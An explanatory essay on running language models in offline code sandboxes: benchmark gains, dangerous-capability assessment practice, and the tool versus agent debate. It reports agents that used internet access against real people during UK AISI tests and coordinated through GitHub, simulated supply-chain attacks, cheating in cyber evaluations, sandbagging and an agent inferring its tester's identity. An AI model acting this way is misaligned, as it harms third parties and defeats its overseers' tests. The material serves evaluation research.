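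Files did greatly reduce token use. Four models used between 88,000 and 103,000 tokens per question with text only, and between 13,000 and 25,000 with the sandbox. Qwen3-Coder's use fell by a factor of eight with almost no loss of accuracy. Searching supplied files needs no network, so an offline sandbox should save just as many tokens.

### Code compared with longer reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model trained through reinforcement learning to write long reasoning before it answers. Zhang and colleagues asked whether an ordinary model that could run code would match one. They compared each of four ordinary models with a related reasoning model, for example DeepSeek V3 with DeepSeek R1. Each model running code had up to ten turns, 16,000 output tokens and four minutes of computing time per problem.

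They also tried teaching the models to use code, without changing their weights. For each kind of task, a model made six attempts at each of five practice problems. The researchers tested the best attempts as examples for the other practice problems, then put the two most helpful ones into the prompt. This cost less than $25 per model for all eight tasks. The table gives average scores for the four pairs of models. These are percentages except in the creativity task, where the score measures how different the chosen words are:

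| Task | Ordinary model, text | With code | With code and two examples | Reasoning model, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (exact instructions) | 35.2 | 41.1 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| Collie (constrained writing) | 26.5 | 41.9 | 53.6 | 39.5 |
| MuSR (reading comprehension) | 56.2 | 48.9 | 62.8 | 53.7 |
| Creativity (unrelated words) | 76.1 | 73.8 | 83.9 | 75.9 |
| Typos (correcting a text) | 52.3 | 46.9 | 70.2 | 57.8 |
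| Countdown (arithmetic puzzle) | 39.7 | 31.3 | 89.5 | 81.6 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 35.0 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 71.8 |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 51.2 | 54.5 | 72.7 | 72.8 |
| Average | 46.6 | 48.3 | 66.5 | 61.9 |

Code alone added less than two points on average and lowered the score on four of the eight tasks. With two examples, the ordinary models overtook the reasoning models on average and used 10 to 80 percent fewer output tokens.

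The examples might have helped without any code, so Zhang and colleagues also gave them to two text-only models. These are averages over the eight tasks:

| Model | Text | Text and examples | Code | Code and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 44.7 | 50.1 | 50.6 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.6 | 53.5 | 50.5 | 68.0 |

For DeepSeek V3, code alone added 5.9 points, examples alone added 5.4, and the two together added 25.4. When examples were included, adding code raised DeepSeek's score by 20 points and Gemini's by 14.5. This is the clearest comparison in the study, and it suggests that much of a sandbox's benefit depends on knowing what to use it for.

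In Countdown, the player combines the numbers from 1 to 10, using each exactly once, to reach a target between 1 and 100. DeepSeek V3 solved 22.1 percent of the puzzles in text, 12.6 percent with code, and 71.6 percent with code and examples. A program that tries every expression would take far too long, but one that tries only plus and minus signs has 1,024 combinations to check and reaches every odd target up to 55. Without the examples, the model apparently didn't write the right kind of program.

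Long reasoning was still much better on AIME. It also differs from a larger token budget, because reasoning models have had further training. Zhang and colleagues did not give code to the reasoning models, but Cheng and colleagues tested Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek and Kimi as reasoning models, and all four improved at mathematics with code. Code therefore seems to help even models that already reason at length.

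### Scores near the ceiling

In mathematics, the sandbox raised GPT-5's score by 10.1 points and Qwen3-Coder's by 15.5, but GPT-5 could have gained at most 12.2. The sandbox reduced GPT-5's errors by about five-sixths and Qwen3-Coder's by about one-fifth. When scores are close to the maximum, the share of errors removed is a better measure of improvement than the number of points gained.

Stronger models now score close to the ceiling on much harder tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. If a model scored that without code, a sandbox could add at most two points. If it used code, we can't tell from the score alone how much the code helped.

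Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many academic fields, leaves more room for improvement. Vellum, an AI software company, lists scores with tools of 57.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 65.0 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. These scores don't separate the effect of Python from that of web search, which could supply the specialised facts that many questions depend on. Testing the same model without tools, with Python alone, and with both Python and search would show how much an offline sandbox contributes.

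Repeated trials can also reveal differences that an average hides. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on simple questions in groups of four. The best five models got 96 to 98 percent of single attempts right, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to succeed consistently across a group. The study did not measure the effect of code, but if a sandbox raised accuracy from 97 to 99 percent and errors were independent, the chance of four correct answers in a row would rise from 89 to 96 percent.

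### Expressing a gain as training compute

Ten points may be easy to gain on one test and very hard on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit called compute-equivalent gain. It expresses a tool's benefit as the extra training compute, meaning the calculation that goes into training a model, that would match it. There are four steps:

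1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the tool.
2. Measure the score p* of the model with the tool.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the tool.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means the tool improved the score as much as five times the training compute would have, and a gain of 1 means no improvement.

Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translation tool and one other tool. It beat GPT-3 on mathematics, factual questions and questions about dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On those tasks, the tools therefore helped as much as multiplying training compute by more than 20. On translation the equivalent multiple was about 1, because Toolformer showed no significant improvement. An offline sandbox could supply the calculator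 and calendar, but not the search engine.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They often had to estimate step 3 from two or three published scores, and the answer depends heavily on how fast scores rise with compute. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds b points. A tool that adds g points then has a compute-equivalent gain of

10^(g/b)

If a tool adds 10 points to a model's score and ten times more training compute would add 20, the tool's gain is about 3, meaning it helps as much as roughly tripling the training compute. If ten times more compute would add only 5 points, the same tool has a gain of 100. The gain can therefore be enormous when extra training barely improves the score, even if the tool isn't especially useful. One combination of fine-tuning and majority voting had an estimated gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics test, and Davidson and colleagues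 regard some of these estimates as implausibly high.

Compute-equivalent gain is meaningless for a task that a text-only model can't do with any amount of training. It also applies to only one kind of task at a time, because more training tends to improve a model at many things, while a calculator improves only its arithmetic. The measure is therefore most useful for roughly comparing tools on the same test, and is a poor guide to what a sandbox adds overall.

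### When code makes a model worse

When Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a sandbox, its scores fell 13.5 points in mathematics and 7.1 in chemistry. They describe the small model as wandering. It took an average of 23.7 turns per task, nearly twice as many as the stronger models, but ran computations in only 2.9 percent of them, compared with 12.5 percent for the stronger models.

Cheng and colleagues fixed much of this by training the model with reinforcement learning on general tasks, such as answering questions about documents it had to find in the sandbox. Afterwards the model averaged 7 turns per task. Its mathematics score rose from 32.5 to 53.3 percent with the sandbox and from 46.0 to 51.0 percent in text-only mode. The sandbox had lowered the model's score by 13.5 points before training and raised it by 2.3 afterwards, so most of the 20.8-point rise in the sandbox score came from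 removing that initial loss and from the model getting better at mathematics in general.

Code can also weaken the reasoning behind a correct answer. Suppose a model uses code to check whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. A program that stops at n = 39 finds only primes, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Testing more values catches the mistake here, but when such a statement is true, no finite number of tests can prove it. A model that relies on tests alone then gives the right answer without having proved it.

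Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this habit tool-induced myopia. They collected 1,679 competition problems that a language model had classified as ones where Python is useful but not sufficient. They tested seven models on 1,000 of these, with and without a code interpreter. Average accuracy rose from 37.8 to 43.3 percent with code. The change ranged from a gain of 19.3 points for OpenAI's o4-mini to a small loss for GPT-4.1-mini.

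The comparison of reasoning included only solutions with correct final answers. Solutions produced with code left out 48.8 percent of the steps in the reference solutions, compared with 46.2 percent for those produced without it. GPT-5, acting as judge, chose the text-only solution in 52.4 percent of comparisons. With code, arithmetic errors were less common, but logic errors and unjustified assumptions were more common.

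These differences are modest and inconsistent. The judge preferred the solutions with code for o4-mini and, by a wide margin, for Claude Opus 4. A solution can also omit reference steps because it takes another valid route. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues read 70 solutions themselves and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3 percent, but they had picked the ones that scored as most suspicious on their measures, so the overall rate is probably much lower.

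The gap between text and code generally widened as the number of tool calls rose. This could mean heavy use of code harms reasoning, but problems that need many runs may also be the hardest to explain.

When one added sentence told GPT-4.1 to treat code as a source of hints and derive the solution mathematically, the judge preferred the new solutions to the old ones 52.7 percent of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0 to 25.1 percent. Training the model on pairs of better and worse solutions raised the preference rate to 58.2 percent and kept accuracy about the same as it was originally, at 27.6 percent. Whether a derivation is worth a loss in accuracy depends on the task. A mathematician who needs a proof can't use an answer without a derivation, though an engineer who needs only a number may not mind.

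Even when running code does no harm, it usually takes more tokens. Cheng and colleagues report that the sandbox reduced total token use by 16 to 51 percent, but all of that reduction came from the long-document tasks. On the other five domains combined, token use rose by a factor of about 1.2 for MiniMax-M2 and Kimi-K2, 2.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 5.9 for Qwen3-Coder. Running the programs took less than 4 percent of the total time, so the added computation comes from the text. In chemistry, DeepSeek used six times as many tokens with the sandbox and gained 1.1 points, which may be due to chance.

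## Why dangerous-capability assessments grant code execution

A sandbox raised some models' scores by 15 points or more, made little difference to others and lowered a few, so anyone testing a model for dangerous capabilities has to decide whether to provide one. Testers usually do, because they want to know the most a model could do for someone determined to misuse it, and that person almost certainly has a computer to run code on.

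### What a failed test shows

AI companies use dangerous-capability assessments to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards it needs. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, the assessments typically cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI research that a model does on its own.

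Success in such a test is strong evidence that a model has the ability being tested, such as finding a certain class of software flaw. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes abilities demonstrated this way as a lower bound on what the system can do. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because it may instead have lacked a tool, run out of tokens, refused to help, or deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

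Let S be all the set-ups that an attacker could realistically build around a model, and let T be the ones that the testers try. If every set-up in T is also in S, then

highest score in T ≤ highest score in S

Adding a sandbox to T can raise the left side but can't lower it. This is true even for a model that does worse with code, as Qwen3-4B did in mathematics, because testers can run the model with and without the sandbox and keep the better score, as an attacker would.

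The inequality applies to true success rates, but measured scores also depend on luck. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50 percent in each of ten set-ups, and testers try each set-up on a different set of 100 tasks. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 58 percent. Testers can correct for this by retesting the highest-scoring set-up on new tasks.

A test can also miss an ability by chance. If a model fails all ten independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With a 26 percent chance of success on each attempt, an attacker who tried 20 times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

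### The attacker's own computer

Some chat services don't let the model run code, but a user can copy a program from the model's reply, run it on their own computer and paste the output or error message into the next message. A harness does the same thing automatically. At two minutes per command, a task with 200 commands would take nearly seven hours by hand, which is tedious but not much of an obstacle to someone planning serious harm.

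Most attackers could let a model run code through the programming interfaces that AI companies sell access to. A short script can pass the model's commands to the user's computer and send back the results. If a company publishes a model's weights, or someone steals them, an attacker can run the entire system privately. A test without a code interpreter therefore measures only what an attacker could do with an advanced AI model without ever running a program.

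A test without code execution can still be useful when the danger comes from the model's advice. Someone with little training might ask how to carry out a laboratory procedure, and the model's written answer would matter more than any program. The Frontier Model Forum describes trials that compare novices using AI assistance with novices using only ordinary online resources. A sandbox might add little to that comparison, but it matters a great deal when an attack consists mostly of finding software flaws or analysing data.

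### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply, requires signatories to minimise the risk of under-elicitation, meaning tests that bring out less than the model can do. The Code lists tools and scaffolding (another word for the harness) among the things signatories can adapt, along with computing budgets, prompts and further training. Their elicitation must at least match what relevant attackers could realistically achieve, and the model must have at least the tools it will have in its expected use.

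Company policies set similar standards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tests designed to approximate the full capability that the relevant attacker could extract, using the strongest system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2024), since replaced, instructed testers to assume that attackers might bypass safety training or steal the model, and to consider what scaffolding, further training and expert prompting could add. Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind equips models with scaffolding so that tests also cover the systems people are likely to build with them.

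These policies let testers choose which tools to give the model. The policies' standard implies code execution, because a realistic attacker has an interpreter. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that a model's result on a test depends on which tools it has, including internet access.

The Forum uses the term "maximal capability evaluations" for tests of what different attackers could obtain under good conditions. It doesn't recommend unlimited effort, because testers should match their effort to the attacker they are worried about. A well-funded group might be able to remove a model's safety restrictions, while a less skilled attacker would rely on easily available tools and common ways around refusals. Both could run Python, which is free and works on almost any computer, so tests for either attacker should include an interpreter.

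The Forum also recommends allowing for better techniques in the future. A model that can't do a task with today's tools may manage it with tools that appear a few months after its release. Testers can leave a safety margin below the danger threshold or give their results an expiry date.

### How testers put an assessment together

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to exploit a weakness in a practice program or computer to find a hidden string of characters, called the flag. UK AISI (2024) used such challenges in early tests of language models.

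Testers first choose which version of the model to test, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends one that is the same as the version due for release, or very similar to it. Safety training complicates this, because a model that refuses to attempt a challenge scores zero whether or not it could have solved it. Some developers therefore keep "low-refusal models" for testing only, sometimes with extra training in the capability that worries them. Developers may also test a model before its training has finished, but methods for estimating how much it will change afterwards are not yet reliable.

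The next choice is the container, which needs the right software and enough memory and must isolate the model's programs from the host machine. UK AISI offers three add-ons for its Inspect testing software. One runs simple groups of containers, another builds more complex environments and adds or removes containers as needed, and the third provides full virtual machines for high-risk tests.

In UK AISI's 2024 tests, models had a Python interpreter, a command shell and a way to edit files. For harder challenges, the institute added specialised software that human contestants use. The best models solved more than half of the challenges aimed at secondary-school students. Without these tools, a model could have explained how to attack the practice program, but in most challenges it couldn't have tried the attack and obtained the flag.

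A budget limits how long the model can work, so even a model with many tools can't show what it can do with them if the budget runs out after the first few commands. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual limits changed the capability it measured, the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve, and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. The last effect makes sense if newer models make better use of long budgets, because a low limit then understates their ability more than that of older models.

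The testers also decide how many times the model may try each challenge. One attempt can fail by bad luck, but a hundred attempts at every challenge would be expensive. UK AISI's open-source tool optstop ends further attempts where the result is already precise enough.

A program can score a capture-the-flag challenge by checking for the flag, which is the same every time. Testers also need to read how the model got its answer, because UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. They should read the failures as well, since a model may score zero because its shell crashed. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to separate faults that are easy to fix, such as a broken tool or a poor prompt, from limits that a determined attacker could overcome in some cases and limits that nobody is likely to overcome soon.

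### Examples from cyber security, biology and AI research

In its cyber tests in the summer of 2026, UK AISI gave agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters so that the agents would have the same tools as a real attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) calls these conditions deliberately permissive. Other cyber tests need no connection because the target can be inside the container, as it was when Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview search for software flaws.

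In October 2026, UK AISI published a test of whether leading coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. Some developers restrict such tools to approved users. If an agent can rebuild a tool from a scientific paper, restricting access to the original offers less protection. The agent needs to run code to build working software and test whether it performs as the paper reports.

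Live network access would make the result of that kind of test harder to interpret, because an agent could find a copy of the tool online without showing that it could rebuild one. Filtered internet access, as in BixBench3, is one compromise.

Anthropic's best-known test of AI research gives the model a program that trains a small language model on ordinary processors. The model has to make the program run faster without breaking it, and its score is

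speed-up = original running time ÷ new running time

Anthropic reported a roughly threefold speed-up in May 2025 and a roughly 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. These would cut a one-hour training run to 20 minutes and about 70 seconds. In the system cards (test reports) it published with new models in 2025, Anthropic estimated that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

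Speeding up a program that trains a small model requires code execution but no network, since the program, its data and the clock can all be on one machine. A language model that only reads the program can suggest improvements, but it can't measure which part is slow, or check whether a change helped and whether the faster version still trains the small model properly. With a sandbox, it can make a change, time the program, keep the change if it works, and try another.

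A speed-up of 52 doesn't mean that Anthropic's research goes 52 times faster. The starting program must have left a lot of room for improvement, and speeding up existing code is only one part of research. The rise from 3 to 52 may also come partly from longer budgets or a better harness, rather than from better models alone. That would matter to someone measuring how much the models themselves had improved, but it hardly matters for a dangerous-capability assessment, because whoever uses the newer model gets the combined result.

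### Why testers cut the network and keep the code

An attacker with a computer usually has an internet connection, so the argument for giving models an interpreter also supports giving them network access. Testers who withhold that access make the test less realistic, but they have three reasons for doing so.

The most urgent reason to run code offline is safety. A program in a well-isolated container can damage only what is in the container, whereas a program with a network connection can affect other people. In July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test. In a small number of runs, agents had used their internet access to act against real people and organisations, which was never part of their task. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* lists several causes the institute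 identified. Nobody had told the agents not to use the open internet for such actions, no system was monitoring the tests as they ran, and the tasks were nearly impossible, which may have pushed the agents towards unusual methods.

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work after making three changes, which UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes:

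- tighter controls on internet access
- monitoring of tests in real time
- a review of how it designs the tests and their environments

Under the new approach, testers must justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. They can still use a live network when a test depends on one.

After its own agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed every other kind of work separately. This allowed OpenAI to bring back code execution without general internet access.

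On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models without live internet access. It said such access was unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The models keep their coding environments, browsers and other computer tools, and can practise searching and browsing in what OpenAI calls an "offline world", a stored and indexed collection of web pages.

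This is OpenAI's own judgement, made when it had strong reasons to disconnect its models. Running the same assessments with and without live internet access would test it. The judgement also covers only "most" assessments, so some may still need the internet.

Even OpenAI's offline systems have some outside connections. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after the July incident the company kept connections for measurements, logging and authentication. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* adds that OpenAI doesn't yet consider complete isolation feasible. The company also monitors what its models do, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) warns against relying on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

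Another reason to cut the network is that a model might look up the answer. If a solution to a challenge is on a public website, a correct answer may show only that the model can use a search engine. The model can still supply that answer to an attacker, but the attacker could probably have found the page alone, so the answer is a poor measure of how much the model adds. This is why the trials with novices give the comparison group ordinary online resources.

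The last reason is repeatability. Websites change, so a model tested in March and another tested in September may face different versions of the same task unless both use the same stored copy of the web. Live access can also let one test run influence another. According to Infosecurity Magazine, one of UK AISI's agents left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and other agents found and used what it left. Those runs were no longer independent, so the usual formula for pass@k would not apply.

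### What an offline test can miss

An offline model can't read about a software flaw disclosed after its training ended. It can't download a specialised program, study a real organisation's public website or exchange messages with a real employee. An offline test may seriously underestimate what the model could do for someone online in attacks that depend on these things.

Testers can supply some of what an offline sandbox lacks by adding software, recent technical documents and a stored copy of the web in advance. This covers only what they expect the model to need, and a capable model might have chosen a program that none of them had thought of. OpenAI at one time let models in some sandboxes install approved kinds of software through an intermediary service, which is more realistic than a fixed set of programs but means the sandbox is no longer fully offline.

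Assessors can also simulate the outside world. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they trust. The simulation let the institute observe this dangerous behaviour without endangering anyone. But simulated employees reply only as their designers arranged, so a model's success in deceiving them is uncertain evidence that it could deceive real people.

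A model may also detect that it is being tested. In April 2026, UK AISI described an experiment in which it placed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that has identified its tester could behave differently from how it would with an ordinary user.

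These gaps make failures harder to interpret than successes. A model that completes a dangerous computing task offline could presumably also do so with a network. If it fails offline, testers have to consider whether it would have succeeded with an internet connection. They could sensibly start offline and consider a closely supervised online test only when a model falls just short and the missing step depends on something they can't copy into the sandbox.

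### Products sold without tools

One objection to testing with tools is that it exaggerates the risk of a product without tools. Suppose a company sells a chatbot that can't run code, refuses most dangerous requests and closes suspicious accounts. Its testers use a version that rarely refuses and give it a sandbox, a large budget and many attempts. Their result doesn't describe what a typical customer could get from the chatbot.

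The company still needs that result. Refusals and account checks may be good safeguards, but the company can't decide how strong they have to be until it knows what the model could do without them. The Frontier Model Forum describes company frameworks that first assess the model's capability without safeguards, and some of these also require an assessment of the overall risk with safeguards in place. The objection is a good reason to do that second assessment and to report the two results separately.

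The lack of an interpreter is a much weaker safeguard than the other two, since a customer can supply one. The company might also add a code tool later, or sell the same model to developers who build their own. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* treats new tools and outside agent frameworks as reasons to test a system again. Testing with tools from the start makes it less likely that such a change will reveal a dangerous capability the first assessment missed.

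The objection is stronger when much of the difficulty lies outside computing. An attacker might need restricted materials, a specialised facility or practical laboratory skill, none of which a sandbox provides. The Frontier Model Forum notes that tests of isolated tasks leave out such barriers. Even realistic trials can remove some of them, because the organisers give participants a clear goal and access to a laboratory. A high score on a computational biology test shows that the model could do the computing, but experts still have to judge how much of the whole attack that represents.

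### Scores that depend on the harness

Another objection is that an assessment with tools measures the harness as much as the model. GPT-6 Astra provides a striking example. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, reported two scores for it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026):

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every company's models | 62.7% |
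| Provider Adapter, with OpenAI's features for managing the model's context | 99.9% |

The two results came out on the same day. Changing the harness, the software around the model, removed almost all of the shortfall. If 80 percent had been a danger threshold, Astra would have been well below it with one harness and well above it with the other.

The objection is correct that neither score measures the model alone, because a model can't play the games without a harness, the software that shows it the grid and relays its moves. The right harness depends on the purpose of the test. To compare models from different companies, testers should hold the harness constant, and the ARC Prize Foundation treats 62.7 percent as Astra's like-for-like score. To find out the most that Astra can do, they should use the better result, 99.9 percent, as a lower bound on its ability. For that purpose, the 62.7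 percent shows only how much a less suitable harness can understate what the model can do.

The Frontier Model Forum makes the same distinction between types of assessment. When developers compare a new model with an older one they already consider safe, it recommends applying prompting techniques consistently to both. When they test whether a model can remove a specific obstacle to serious harm, it recommends finding out what an attacker could achieve in good conditions. A standard harness that suits the older model better than the new one could make the new model look safer than it is.

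A company may also have less incentive to build a good harness for a dangerous-capability assessment than for a public benchmark. It benefits from a high benchmark score, but a low score in the assessment may let it release a model sooner or with fewer safeguards. A simple check is whether the safety tests use a harness at least as good as the one that produced the company's advertised scores. The Forum recommends keeping assessment teams suitably separate from development teams. UK AISI has offered to pay outsiders for new agent scaffolds, which reduces its dependence on any one company's effort.

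A harness can contain so much help that the test becomes misleading. If experts write the exact steps of an attack into it, the model only has to follow them, and a high score partly reflects what the experts knew. Whether to count that score depends on whether an attacker could get the same harness. Features that help a model keep track of a long task are useful for almost anything, so a company may include them in its ordinary products, while far fewer people have access to instructions that only a few specialists could write.

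## What the model can hand back when it cannot act

An offline assessment ends when someone scores what came out of the sandbox. In ordinary use, that output goes to a person who can do something with it. The claim that removing a model's actuators does not limit what it can compute and hand to a person rests on four premises:

1. Some results are useful for their content, such as a design, a proof or a program.
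2. A model in an offline sandbox can compute some of that content from its training, its prompt, the installed software and the supplied files.
3. The content fits through the answer channel.
4. The answer reaches a person who is willing and able to act on it.

When a result meets all four conditions, removing the model's actuators stops the model from acting directly, but the person still receives the content and can use it.

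Many tasks fail at least one premise. A description of a flight booking is no substitute for making the booking. The data-processing inequality implies that a model can't compute today's exchange rate from files that hold no information about it. A yes-or-no answer can't convey a bridge design, and a person who receives the full design may be unable to build the bridge.

Unlike a fact, a program that the model returns can act once somebody runs it outside. Suppose a shop owner wants a script that emails customers whose orders are late. The model can write it offline and test it on an uploaded list of orders, with a dummy function in place of the mail service. The owner then installs the script on a computer with access to the shop's mail account, and it sends messages every night, even though the model never had a network connection. Similarly, Google's data centres run AlphaEvolve's scheduling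 rule because people took the program and put it to use.

The script has whatever permissions the owner gives it, but it can't adapt to unexpected changes as the model could. If the mail service changes its format, the script fails, and the owner has to give the error message to the model. Without a network, the model still gets some feedback from the world, but more slowly and only through a person.

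### Anthropic's search for software flaws

The clearest example is Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes using the model to look for unknown security flaws in widely used software. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no connection to the internet or other systems, and asked the model in a short prompt to find a flaw.

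In a typical run, the model read the code, guessed where it might go wrong, and ran the program to check. It repeated this as often as it needed, sometimes adding code to show what the program was doing internally. At the end it returned either a statement that it had found nothing or a bug report with steps to reproduce the problem.

The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain something interesting. Starting with the highest-rated files, the researchers ran many copies of the model in parallel and gave each a different file to concentrate on, so that they wouldn't all find the same flaw. Another copy then read each report and filtered out flaws that were real but unimportant.

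One target was OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up one critical flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the critical flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. The cost of finding the flaw is therefore closer to the cost of the whole search.

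Software suits premise 2 unusually well because the program in the container is an exact copy of the one people use, so the model could experiment on the software itself. A model that studies a bridge or a disease offline has only descriptions and measurements.

Many of the results were also easy to confirm, because the researchers focused on errors in how programs handle memory, which a standard checking tool can detect while the program runs. When Anthropic sent the developers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, all of them were real.

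Rating how serious a flaw is takes more judgement. Professional reviewers read 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them, and were within one level in 98 percent. However, Anthropic sends its reviewers the flaws that look most severe, so these reports may not be typical of the thousands that remained unreviewed.

Most of these figures come from Anthropic, which made the model, but there is some outside evidence. Epoch AI, a research institute, collected reports from companies that had worked with Anthropic on the project. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged the model as good as elite security researchers, though it found no entirely new classes of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said leading models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Both companies were Anthropic's partners,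 but they knew their own software well enough to recognise a useless report.

None of these results measure capability amplification. To measure it, the researchers would have to repeat the search with a model that could only read the code. The results do show that a model with no actuators can return something valuable, and that the same content is valuable to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to attack a program, left it running overnight and had a complete, working attack in the morning.

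### Tools and agents

People were debating whether to separate calculation from action long before language models could do much of either. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute, an AI safety organisation, for neglecting the idea. He contrasted two designs, a tool and an agent, which both calculate the action that would most increase some quantity, given a fixed data set. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's likely effects and the main alternatives, while the agent carries out the action.

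Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. He expected a very intelligent tool to be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent, since it would have no goal of its own and no reason to mislead anyone.

One objection was that a tool has to collect data to make good recommendations, and collecting data is a form of action. Karnofsky replied that the tool works with the data it has. If more data would help, it can tell the user what to collect and why. A model in an offline sandbox can do the same, as when a simulation of thrown balls shows that the user should measure their speed.

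Karnofsky's proposal and the four premises both depend on the fact that a system does the same calculation whether or not it can act on the result, so removing its ability to act still leaves the result. Karnofsky found this reassuring because a person would decide what happened next. It is less reassuring when assessing dangerous capabilities, because the person deciding may use the result to cause harm.

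A language model with a sandbox has features of both an agent and a tool. Like an agent, it may run hundreds of commands on one task, choosing each based on the results of the last. But only its answer leaves the machine, so to the user it is a tool.

That matters for the best-known reply to Karnofsky, an essay by the writer Gwern. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) makes an economic argument and an argument about intelligence. The economic argument is that people want to arrive, not to receive directions, so they will prefer a system that does the whole job. A person in the process also slows it down. If people's work takes up a share h of the total time, then even infinitely fast software can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most

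1 / h

Software can make a process at most twice as fast if people account for half the time, and can save at most 10 percent of the time if they account for 90 percent.

The argument about intelligence is that a system thinks better if it can choose its own actions, such as what to read, how long to calculate and which experiment to run. An agent can always decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool. Lin and Xu's proof about models with Python has the same form. Both arguments share a weakness, because they depend on the system declining when it should, and the small Qwen3-4B did not.

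Many of the actions Gwern lists don't need a network. A model in an offline sandbox can't gather new data, but it can decide how much to calculate, store notes in files and use other software. Gwern's argument about intelligence is therefore much stronger against a system that maps one input to one output than against a model with an offline sandbox. The economic argument is equally strong against both, because either way a person has to carry out the result.

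A short essay, *Tools want to become agents*, adds that an AI tool's best advice may be to let it act as an agent, since the AI is one of the resources available for a plan. If the owner of a small company asks how to answer customers faster, a model might recommend giving it access to the company's inbox. That advice could be honest and even correct, but the owner can still refuse or ask for the best plan that doesn't involve giving the model access.

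### When checking protects the user

A person who receives an answer can inspect it, ask for changes or reject it. This works well where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, as with many memory errors and most equations, but badly when there are too many answers to check, when a harmful answer looks like a good one, or when the person wants to cause harm.

Mythos Preview quickly produced more reports than people could handle. When Anthropic published its account, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws the model had found. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* cites a July 2026 survey of more than 80 senior security leaders in the United States, in which 37 percent said their biggest barrier was finding more flaws than they can fix. This is Gwern's limit in practice, since faster discovery helps defenders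 very little once nearly all the time goes into checking and repair.

Checking a random sample of a model's answers takes less work than checking all of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed this in *Superintelligence* (2014) for an "oracle", a system that can only answer questions. Suppose an oracle gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. A person who checks 60 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. If only one of the 1,000 is wrong, the chance falls to 6 percent. Sampling is therefore useful for estimating how reliable a system usually is, but it will probably miss a single dangerous answer.

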